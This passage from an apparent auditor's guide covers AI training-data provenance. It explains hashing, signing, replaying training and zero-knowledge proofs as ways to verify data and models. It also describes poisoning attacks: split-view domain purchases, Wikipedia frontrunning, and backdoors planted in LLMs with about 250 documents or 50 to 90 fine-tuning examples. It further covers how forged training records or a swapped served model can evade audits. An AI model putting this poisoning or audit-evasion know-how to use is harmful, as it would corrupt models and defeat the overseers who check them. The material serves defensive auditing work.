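The links in SPDX and CycloneDX are most useful after someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, because a program can then find every model whose bill of materials lists it. But a bill of materials usually describes whole datasets. It might have one line for a crawl of two billion pages, so the auditor also needs the developer's own list of individual pages.

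No program can tell from the file alone whether an entry is true, so an automatic check will accept "Source: public repositories" even if it is false. In September 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat wrote that the technical standards for machine-readable provenance were still unfinished, and that the documents AI companies publish about their systems rely heavily on text written by people. Auditors should expect to find several formats within one company, as well as a spreadsheet.

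### Two tests from financial audit

Financial auditors check accounts against invoices in both directions. In vouching, they start from an entry in the accounts and look for the invoice behind it, which exposes invented entries. In tracing, they start from an invoice and look for the entry, which exposes omitted transactions.

For training data, vouching means picking an example that the model learned from and looking for its source record. Tracing means picking a source record and looking for its data in the training set.

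Suppose the coding assistant learned from one million files, and the developer's register of sources has 500 entries. The auditor draws 300 files at random and tries to trace each one to an entry in the register. Three have no entry, and all three came from a folder that a researcher copied from an old project. The auditor therefore estimates that 10,000 of the million files have no entry, and can be 95 per cent confident that the true number is below about 26,000.

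The auditor then draws 50 entries from the register and traces them forward to the training set. One entry describes 20,000 examples of secure code bought from a supplier. None of these examples are in the training set, and the processing logs don't record why. Somebody may have mistyped a folder name, or an insider may have removed the examples to make the assistant write less secure code.

Vouching samples files, so it could not have found the missing examples, and tracing could not have found the researcher's folder because the folder had no entry to sample. An auditor who has time for only one test should choose vouching if the concern is planted data, since an attacker who adds files has little reason to register them properly. Tracing suits a claim like "we trained the model on 20,000 examples of secure code".

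As in the hiring example, the auditor has to draw files for vouching from the training logs, because the developer's list may be incomplete. For tracing, the auditor needs the filter logs, because developers remove a lot of data for good reasons. Duplicates also cause false alarms. If two sources contain the same file and the developer keeps one copy, that copy should point to both sources' entries.

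When every file carries the identifier of its source, a program can check all one million files against the register in both directions. The auditor can then use the sample to check whether each file really came from the source named in its entry, which the program can't judge. An attacker can give a planted file the identifier of a genuine source, and somebody can detect this only by comparing the file with a copy from outside the company.

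### Web crawls

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically. The developer can have it record each page's address, content and download time, so these records are often the most complete that an auditor sees. However, they give the least assurance that the data is trustworthy, because anyone can publish a web page.

The NSA points out that nobody has vetted an original version of a crawled page, so a developer has nothing trustworthy to compare the download with. It suggests relying on agreement between sites. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to poison them all. This works less well for rare material, such as the manual for obscure software, which may exist on only one site. Sites that automatically republish other people's text may also help an attacker.

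The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly. A hospital training a small model on its own records can follow that advice, but the developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to, because such models learn largely from the public web.

If the developer used someone else's crawl, the auditor asks which edition it was and whether the developer's copy matches the published one. If the developer ran its own crawl, the auditor can compare a sample of pages with a public archive's copies from about the same date. A difference needs an explanation, though many pages change every hour for innocent reasons.

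### Data from labelling firms

Labelling firms pay people to write examples or to rate a model's answers. The developer usually sees the finished work but may not know who did it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for this data and call for research into how suppliers could prove that their data is sound, such as by keeping a record of everyone who handled it.

The auditor can ask for the contract, the instructions to the workers, the names of subcontractors and a code for the worker behind each example. With worker codes, a developer that finds a bad example can pull out everything else the same person wrote. Otherwise, the developer may have to discard the whole delivery.

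Invoices and delivery logs are good starting points for tracing because the supplier produced them. If the supplier delivered 50,000 examples and the training set lists 50,600 under its name, the other 600 need an explanation. Tracing is harder when a worker saves time by having a chatbot write the answers, because the developer then records synthetic examples as human work and nobody has recorded which model wrote them.

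### User data

The maker of the coding assistant may train on customers' conversations and ratings. A usable record of each example lists the product, the date and the privacy setting the customer had chosen at the time. The record should use a code in place of the customer's name, so that an auditor can trace the example without learning who typed it.

The auditor can test the developer's promises directly by opening two accounts, refusing permission for training on only one of them, and typing a different made-up phrase into each. Some months later, the auditor searches the collected training data for both phrases. The phrase from the opted-out account should be absent. If the other phrase is missing as well, the test proves little, because the developer may not have used any conversations from that period.

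Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others did not explain whether or how the companies remove a person's data from their training data on request. Deletion is also hard to reconcile with a database that never erases anything. One solution is to delete the text but keep an entry with the date and reason for its removal, so that the text isn't reported as missing when the data is traced.

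### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text or images that a model produced for use in training. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each example. One reason is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data. A model with a hidden bias might write harmless-looking examples, and a second model trained on them can pick up the bias. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model, so an auditor can learn more from knowing which model generated the examples than from reading them.

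The auditor therefore has to check the training records of the model that generated the data, and perhaps those of the model before it. The trail often ends at another company's model, and the auditor should state in the report where it ends.

The model that generated the training data can also affect the licence. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, whose developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms prohibited using that output to develop competing models. Lawyers disagree about whether the terms bind someone who didn't generate the output, which is another reason to record who generated it.

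### Missing and wrong licences in public datasets

Many developers build on public datasets. The best-known study of these datasets' documentation is now three years old. Mahari and colleagues audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets, all for fine-tuning. Reviewers gathered every licence reported for each dataset, looked for one that the dataset's creators had applied to the data itself, and sorted it by permitted use. If a dataset had several licences, they went by the strictest.

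They compared the results with the labels on three websites where developers look for data.

| Website | No licence given | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

After the review, 31 per cent of the datasets still had no licence that anybody could find. Many of the wrong labels arose because contributors mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

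The "too permissive" column includes datasets for which the website gave no licence but the author had forbidden commercial use, as well as those labelled as commercial for which the reviewers found no licence. A narrower count is more useful to a company choosing data. On Hugging Face, 462 datasets had a label that permitted commercial use, but the authors had restricted 122 of them (26 per cent) to non-commercial or academic purposes. On GitHub, the figure was 11 per cent.

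The origins of the text were also hard to trace. Collections tended to cite academic papers without listing the original sources, so volunteers read about 500 of the papers to find them. Even so, 7 per cent of the datasets had "undisclosed web" pages among their sources. An auditor can't assume that these rates still hold, or that they apply to a frontier developer's private data. The findings do show that a licence copied from a download page is poor evidence and that the auditor should go back to the author's own statement.

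### How much developers disclose

Little public information is available about the data used to train commercial models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they publish each of 100 pieces of information. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in the 2025 edition. Twelve of the 100 items concerned how a company acquired its data, and five concerned the data's properties, such as its size and languages.

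| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from talking about their data. Anthropic, for example, settled one case for $1.5 billion. IBM's perfect score shows that disclosure is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask where the data came from.

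The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall is real, since companies withheld facts they had published before. But the two averages are not directly comparable, because 55 of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several questions stricter.

An auditor can't use these scores to judge the companies' internal records. The Index gives points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good, and a developer that publishes nothing may still keep an excellent register. The questions about sources also cover only the five largest of each kind, so a poisoned source could easily be too small to be listed.

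The companies' models date from May 2025 or earlier, before EU law required a public summary of training content. Comparing later editions of the Index with the 2025 edition could therefore show whether the law has made a difference.

### Accuracy and representativeness

To measure accuracy, the auditor has specialists relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and another specialist settles any disagreements. If 24 of 400 labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 6 per cent, give or take 2.3 percentage points. With provenance records, the auditor can also work out the rate for each supplier, which matters because one supplier could be getting a third of its labels wrong even when the overall rate is 6 per cent.

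The auditor judges whether data is representative by comparing it with the people the system will serve or the tasks it will perform. If 40 per cent of a bank's code is in the old programming language COBOL, a coding assistant trained on very little COBOL is a poor fit, even if the rest of its training data is good.

Mahari and colleagues made this kind of comparison for spoken languages. They gave each country a score:

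*S* = sum over all languages of (*p* × *n*)

Here *p* is the share of a country's people who speak a language, and *n* is the number of datasets that contain it. If 60 per cent of a country's people speak a language found in 900 datasets, and the other 40 per cent speak one found in five, the country scores 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 5 = 542. If everybody spoke the first language, it would score 900. English-speaking and western European countries scored highest, and much of Asia, Africa and South America scored low. The score is crude, because a dataset with ten sentences in a language counts as much as one with ten million. Even where a language seemed well covered, the text almost always came from North American or European creators and websites.

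### Pages that change after somebody lists them

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit the delay. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. This is called split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and the developer see different pictures at the same address.

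At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each of the ten datasets studied for less than $60 a year. One of these, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains hosting its images had expired in the meantime.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and counted the visitors, sending back an error message instead of a picture. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

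They also searched two datasets for real attacks by looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found no malicious case, only a domain speculator whose site returned adverts. An auditor can run the same search on a client's data by comparing the date each domain last changed owner with the date the compiler listed it.

The main remedy is for the dataset's compiler to publish a hash of every picture, so that the developer can discard any that have changed. By the paper's 2024 revision, six of the datasets had adopted such checks, and the most popular download program could run them. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes. LAION had released hashes for one collection, but they covered only the text of the link and the caption, so they could not be used to detect a changed picture.

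Hash checks also throw away good data. By August 2022, about 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release. None of the changes the researchers sampled looked malicious. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, and any change to a file alters its hash. A developer who wants the data therefore has an incentive to switch the check off. Nearly all the third-party download programs for two older face datasets ignored the published hashes. The auditor should ask for the download log and look for rejected files, because a log with no rejections would suggest that the check never ran.

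Hashes don't protect Wikipedia data against an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can work out when a given article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Moderators usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but the edits remain in the published copy. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in this way. Carlini and colleagues have told Wikipedia about the weakness.

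A developer who downloads the official copy of Wikipedia can record the right source, date and matching hash, and still train on a malicious edit. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order or hold back recent edits for review, as the NSA recommends. Developers can compare the copy with a later one and drop text that moderators have since removed. But these measures all depend on a moderator noticing the edit, and an edit that looks correct to a human reader will still be in the later copy.

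## Showing that data and model are unaltered

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has changed a web page's content since the developer copied it, but they can't expose a malicious edit that was already on the page. To show that a finished model is also unaltered, an auditor follows the data and model through five stages, from the collected data to the model that customers use.

| Stage | What the developer records | What the auditor recomputes | What a match proves |
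|---|---|---|---|
| Data as collected | A hash of every file, and a signed fingerprint of the whole set | The hashes of the stored files | Nobody has changed the files since the signature |
| Data as trained on | A signed log of every processing step, and hashes of the batches | The processing steps | This output came from that input and that script |
| Training run | Checkpoints, settings and the order of the data | Selected stretches of the training | Those stretches ran roughly as logged |
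| Finished weights | A signed list of the hashes of the model's files | The hash of each file | The holder of the key approved exactly these files |
| Model being served | A log of the files each server loaded, or a statement signed by the chip | The hashes of those files, and answers to test prompts | The server loaded the approved files |

Hashing files and checking signatures are easy and routine. The training run is much harder to check, because weights look nothing like the data that produced them. No published method appears able to link a frontier model to its training data.

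### One fingerprint for a million files

SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a hash of 32 bytes. The hashes of the coding assistant's roughly one million files fit in a list of about 32 megabytes, which the developer can sign on the day of collection. An auditor who later hashes the stored files and compares the results with the list can identify every file that has changed.

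The list gets unwieldy for larger datasets. For a crawl of two billion pages it takes up 64 gigabytes, and the auditor needs all of it to check the signature, even if only one page is in doubt.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into one. Suppose there are 1,048,576 (2^20) files. A program hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after 20 rounds in total, a single 32-byte hash remains, called the root. A change to any file changes the root, so the developer only has to sign the root.

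To check one file, the auditor hashes it and asks the developer for the neighbouring hash. Hashing the two together gives a hash one level up, and the auditor repeats the step with that hash and its neighbour. After 20 neighbours, the auditor reaches the root and compares it with the signed one. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. For two billion pages, the auditor needs only 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

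With a Merkle tree, the developer can prove that one file belongs to the signed set without showing the others, which helps when the others include licensed books or personal information. The auditor should choose which files to check after the developer has signed the tree's root hash. Otherwise the developer could restore the original versions of just those files and sign a root that includes them.

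A match for one file doesn't show whether the others are unaltered, so an auditor with access to the storage should recompute the root from all the files. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 100 terabytes takes about 28 hours, and several machines can share the work. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the tree whether the training program also read files stored elsewhere.

### What the joint guidance recommends

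The data security guidance that the NSA and its partner agencies issued in May 2025 relies heavily on hashes and signatures. It advises organisations to sign data and every revision of it, and to check hashes whenever they store or move data. It also recommends keeping the data and its provenance records in a signed, write-once database, so that no single person or organisation can change the data undetected.

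The agencies want digital signatures that could withstand a quantum computer, which might one day forge today's common signatures. This matters if a developer expects to rely on a signature in a dispute ten years from now. The agencies also recommend processing data in secure enclaves and having trusted certificate authorities vouch for the keys. Data from user feedback needs the same protection as the original training data.

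This is sensible advice for keeping data intact, but it does not include a test of whether a model learned from that data.

### Logging every change to the data

Developers rarely train on data exactly as they collected it. The coding assistant's maker removes duplicates and then runs a filter, and each step produces a new set of files with a new root. A useful log entry contains the input's root, the script's hash and settings, the output's root, and the signature of the account that ran the script.

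When the auditor reruns the script, the output's root should match the one in the log. This works only if the script gives the same result every time. If it keeps whichever duplicate a machine processes first, a rerun may produce a different root even though nothing was altered, so the developer should set a fixed processing order. When a full rerun takes too much computation, the auditor can test a filter on a sample of files, as long as the filter judges each file separately. Removing duplicates is harder to test this way because the script compares files with one another.

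Each step in the log should also start from the root that the previous step ended with. If the step that removed duplicates ended with one root and the filter started from a different one, somebody changed the data in between.

Each entry in the log can include the hash of the previous entry, so an edited entry will not match the hash stored in the next one. An administrator who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the altered entry onwards. Write-once storage makes this harder. The developer can also send the latest hash to the auditor every day. A rebuilt log would not match the hashes the auditor already holds.

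The last entries come from the training program, which can log a hash of each batch of examples as it reads them. The auditor checks that every file in the batch belongs to the signed tree. However, an intruder who can edit the training program can make it read one batch and log the hash of another.

### Planting test files

A log can show that a filter ran, but not that it worked. To check this, the auditor can add test files to the raw data. For example, if the filter is meant to remove files that contain passwords, the auditor could add 60 files with invented passwords and 60 similar files without any, and keep a list of their hashes.

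If the filter removes all 60 files with passwords, the sampling formula for access approvals gives 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than 4.9 per cent of such files. If it also removes 15 of the harmless files, its false-positive rate on files like these is about 25 per cent, and the developer may be losing a lot of good data.

The result applies only to passwords that resemble the invented ones. The people who run the filter must not know which files are tests, and before training, somebody has to remove any test files that the filter missed. According to the NSA guidance, nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at web scale, but developers should provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters are effective.

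### Signing the finished model

A finished model is a folder of files. It holds the weights, often split into dozens of parts, along with settings and a tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. Changing the settings can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same, so a signature should cover the whole folder.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing models. The signing tool hashes every file, writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change. An auditor can use the same software to hash the files again, compare them with the manifest, and check the signature.

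Developers can sign with their own key, with a certificate from an authority, or through Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that ties each signature to an account, such as a work email address, and records the signature in a public log. A company can search that log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the files are safe. If somebody poisoned the training data in March, the engineer who releases the model in June will sign the poisoned version without knowing it. A thief with the engineer's key can sign anything. The auditor therefore also asks who can use the key, what they check before signing, and how the company would cancel a stolen key.

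A build attestation records how a file was produced. In conventional software, the system that turns source code into a finished program signs a statement listing the hashes of its inputs, the steps it ran, and the hash of its output. For the coding assistant, the inputs would be the training data's root, the training code, the settings, and any earlier model that training started from, and the output would be the weights. The auditor compares the data's root with the one the developer signed after the last processing step, and checks the weights against the manifest.

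A signed attestation listing a model's training data catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer training on last year's version of the dataset. But the training platform produces the attestation, and an intruder who controls the platform can make it sign a false one. To find out whether the weights came from the listed data, the auditor has to test the training itself.

### Recomputing part of the training

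Retraining the model would be the most direct test, but it would cost as much as the original run. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed repeating only parts of the training. They wanted to let a company prove that it had trained a model, for example after a thief claimed the model as their own.

In each training step, the program reads a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. For a proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which examples went into each batch, their hashes, and the settings. The developer signs the record and can publish a dated copy of the signature. The hashes let the developer keep the data private until the auditor asks for it, but prevent the developer from inventing data afterwards to fit the weights.

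The auditor first checks where training started. If the developer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test shows whether those weights look like draws from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so does any model before it. Each extra proof makes an honest developer more likely to fail. If an honest proof passes 95 per cent of the time, a chain of three such proofs will pass only 86 per cent of the time.

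The auditor then loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches, and measures how far the result is from the developer's next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues suggest doing this for the *Q* largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because honest training tends to move the weights in small steps. If a pass has *S* steps, the auditor repeats *Qk*/*S* of the training.

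The developer also has to hand over the data for those steps. After *E* passes, the expected share of the dataset that the auditor has seen is:

1 − (1 − *Qk*/*S*)^*E*

An auditor who repeats a tenth of each pass covers 10 per cent of the data after one pass and 27 per cent after three.

Storage can be expensive too. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 140 terabytes. Training most large models also involves running averages of past adjustments, which the developer has to save if the auditor is to repeat the steps.

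### The chance of finding an altered segment

Suppose the coding assistant's training run has 1,000 segments, and the auditor recomputes 20 chosen at random. This takes about 2 per cent of the compute used in the original training. If an intruder altered one segment, the auditor has a 2 per cent chance of picking it.

If the intruder altered 50 segments, each pick has about a 95 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that at least one of the 20 picks is an altered segment is:

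1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The chance of finding an altered segment is about 64 per cent. Recomputing just under 60 segments would raise it to 95 per cent. If only one segment had been altered, the auditor would have to recompute 950 of the 1,000 to have the same chance of finding it.

Replay is therefore a reasonable way to catch a developer who trained on undeclared data throughout the run, but it will probably miss an intruder who inserted a few poisoned batches into one segment. These figures also assume that the auditor can recognise an altered segment after recomputing it, which is not always possible.

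### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) used in training split long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order, especially on another type of chip. The differences are tiny at first, but every later step builds on them. Two runs of the same training, with no tampering, can therefore end with slightly different weights and completely different hashes.

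The auditor has to accept a result that is close enough to the developer's. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) measures the error by dividing the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent. If the limit on this error is too strict, honest developers will fail the check, but if it is too loose, tampering could go undetected.

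This tolerance turned out to be a serious weakness. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forged records could pass the check using a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how training works. Some of them had worked on the original method, which makes their criticism more convincing.

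The alternative is to remove the differences, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They trained at a higher precision than they needed and rounded the intermediate results. A value close to a rounding boundary could still round up on one chip and down on another, so the developer also shares rounding decisions with the auditor. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of the language model GPT-2 with 117 million.

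With identical results, the auditor can compare hashes again and doesn't need a tolerance. But frontier models are far larger and train on thousands of chips at once, and these experiments don't show that the method would work at that scale.

### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning is meant to stop cheats who want to spend less on computing than honest training costs. Choi and colleagues consider a developer who will spend almost anything to hide a model's training data, and who might look for a second, innocent-looking dataset that could have produced the same weights.

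Their method, proof-of-training-data, makes this harder by computing a random seed from the data. In simplified notation:

seed = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes one letter in one example, the seed changes, and the new order of the examples no longer fits the saved checkpoints.

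The auditor can test whether the data and model match without repeating the training, because a model briefly does better on text it has just learned from. For each example in a sample of the training data, the auditor subtracts the model's prediction error on that example from its average error on text that the developer kept out of training. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example, and then fade.

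Choi and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained in 18 segments, and on published checkpoints of other models with up to one billion weights. They also faked records in several ways. When they joined two different training runs, traces of the earlier data in the model ended abruptly at the join. Checkpoints they invented by blending two real ones lacked the expected jumps.

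The method can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data a developer secretly left out. The auditor sets a threshold so that 10 per cent of the text kept out of training shows a jump below it. If 5 per cent of the declared examples also fall below the threshold, at most about half of the declared examples can be missing, since missing examples should behave like text that the model never saw. In the experiments, this estimate was close to the truth for honest training and clearly higher when the researchers had left out half the data or more. Because it is only an upper limit, the auditor has to retrain the segment to confirm that anything is missing.

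Undeclared additions are harder to find because the auditor doesn't have the extra examples to test. When the researchers added 5 per cent of undeclared computer code to one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining it revealed the addition. The new tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, excluding any retraining.

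A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors. This is a serious gap, because Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. The method also misses small direct edits to the weights. If the poisoned documents are in the declared data, the developer passes every test, because the model was trained on them as declared.

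The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively on their most capable models, so the method would miss an important part of their training. The auditor also needs to see the data and weights and have suitable hardware for the retraining. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

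### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer keep the data and the weights secret. The developer first commits to both by giving the auditor a fingerprint of each that matches nothing else. It then expresses the training as additions and multiplications of whole numbers and proves that the new weights result from the committed data and the old weights.

The auditor can check the calculation without repeating it. A series of random challenges reduces a claim about millions of multiplications to a claim about one randomly chosen point, where a false claim almost certainly fails. Some functions in a language model are hard to write as additions and multiplications, so the developer instead proves that each of their results appears in a public table of correct answers.

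*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training small additions to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. Proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. The commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. The auditor could check the proof in less than four seconds.

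At that rate, proving that the larger model was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, one at a time, would take about 93 days on the single GPU the researchers used. More GPUs would shorten this, but pretraining uses far more data and changes all the weights.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques. They cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each step of an image model. Their method instead proves a model's score on a test. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer can't prepare the model for them.

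The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the researchers benchmarked. It uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor needs a way to link this copy to the real model.

Although the "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", the method can provide only a clue about which data a model was trained on. If the model predicts a particular document unusually well, that document may have been in its training data.

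### Letting the chip vouch for the training

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and includes it in a statement signed with a key that the manufacturer built in. A training program inside the enclave could compute the data's Merkle root as it read the files, train the model, and add the root and the hash of the finished weights to the signed statement. The auditor would check the manufacturer's certificate, confirm that the program was the one they had reviewed, and compare the root with the one the developer signed before training.

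This should be much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements from earlier studies in which image models in Intel enclaves took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as usual. Those models were answering queries rather than training, and were tiny compared with a frontier model.

The auditor also has to trust the chip. Its protection can fail because of an error in its internal code or a side-channel attack, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. At the highest assurance level, auditors therefore take sample chips apart. Even with a perfect chip, the attestation covers only what happened inside the enclave. If the training program accepts instructions from outside, the run can be compromised although the attestation is correct.

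| Method | Cost | Demonstrated on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The share of training repeated, plus storage | Image models | Forged records can pass |
| Exact replay | The share of training repeated, plus higher precision | Up to 117 million weights | Small models only; the auditor needs the data |
| Proof-of-training-data | About 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | Up to 1 billion weights | Misses small additions; unsuitable for reinforcement learning |
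| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | About 5 to 13 minutes per example | Up to 13 billion weights | Too slow for pretraining |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | About 2 minutes for the largest model | Up to 13 billion weights | Doesn't cover the training data |
| Hardware attestation | 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time | Older image models answering queries | Depends on trust in the chip |

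An auditor of a frontier developer today would have to rely mainly on signed logs and good security around the training machines, and could add a random replay of training if the developer agreed to pay for it. This would make it difficult to swap the whole dataset unnoticed, but a few hundred extra documents could still go undetected.

### Is this the model that customers get?

An auditor may thoroughly check one model while customers use another. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. They point out that a cryptographic proof about a model applies to the files the developer committed to, not to the running service. To cover the service, the auditor also needs evidence such as a chip's attestation or signed logs of the files the servers loaded.

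The simplest check is to hash the files on the servers and compare the hashes with those in the signed manifest. A mismatch may be innocent, since developers often compress a model's weights to make it run faster. The developer should log this conversion like any other change, so that the auditor can repeat it, and then sign the compressed version. A matching file on the disk doesn't prove that the server has loaded it into memory. An enclave can help by hashing the weights as it loads them.

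An auditor without access to the servers can send the same prompts to the service and to the audited copy, and compare the answers or the word probabilities. Rounding differences affect this comparison, so the auditor needs many prompts and a statistical test. The test can reveal that the developer has switched to a smaller model, but probably not that someone has added a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The prompts should come from ordinary customer accounts, because a dishonest developer could send the auditor's requests to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

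In principle, the developer could attach a zero-knowledge proof to every answer. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured how long this takes for a very simple model with 110 weights. An ordinary answer took 4.7 microseconds, while a proof took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long.

The developer can use less computation by proving only a random sample of answers and recording hashes of the rest, so that it can't change them later. Suppose it has to prove one answer in 1,000, and learns which ones only after giving them. If it secretly used a different model for 1,000 requests from one customer, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. If it did so for a single request, the chance is 0.1 per cent.

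## Searching the training data for planted examples

Hashes, signed logs and replayed training can't expose documents that an attacker planted before the developer signed the data, so an auditor has to search the data itself. How hard the search is depends on how many documents an attack needs.

### How few documents an attack needs

Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker had to plant as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker had to control 0.1 per cent of it, the largest models would be fairly safe, because 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, each on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents.

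The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Souly and colleagues planted documents to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect with perplexity, a score that rises when a text is hard for a language model to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised the score by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

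The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the trigger work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a curve to these results in which a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about five examples, although they caution that other curves would fit too.

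People who quote the number 250 often omit the experiment's limits. It taught models of up to 13 billion weights to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and frontier models are far larger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data on command.

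Clean training also weakened the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers removed it almost completely. But those examples targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a real developer would not know to correct.

### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

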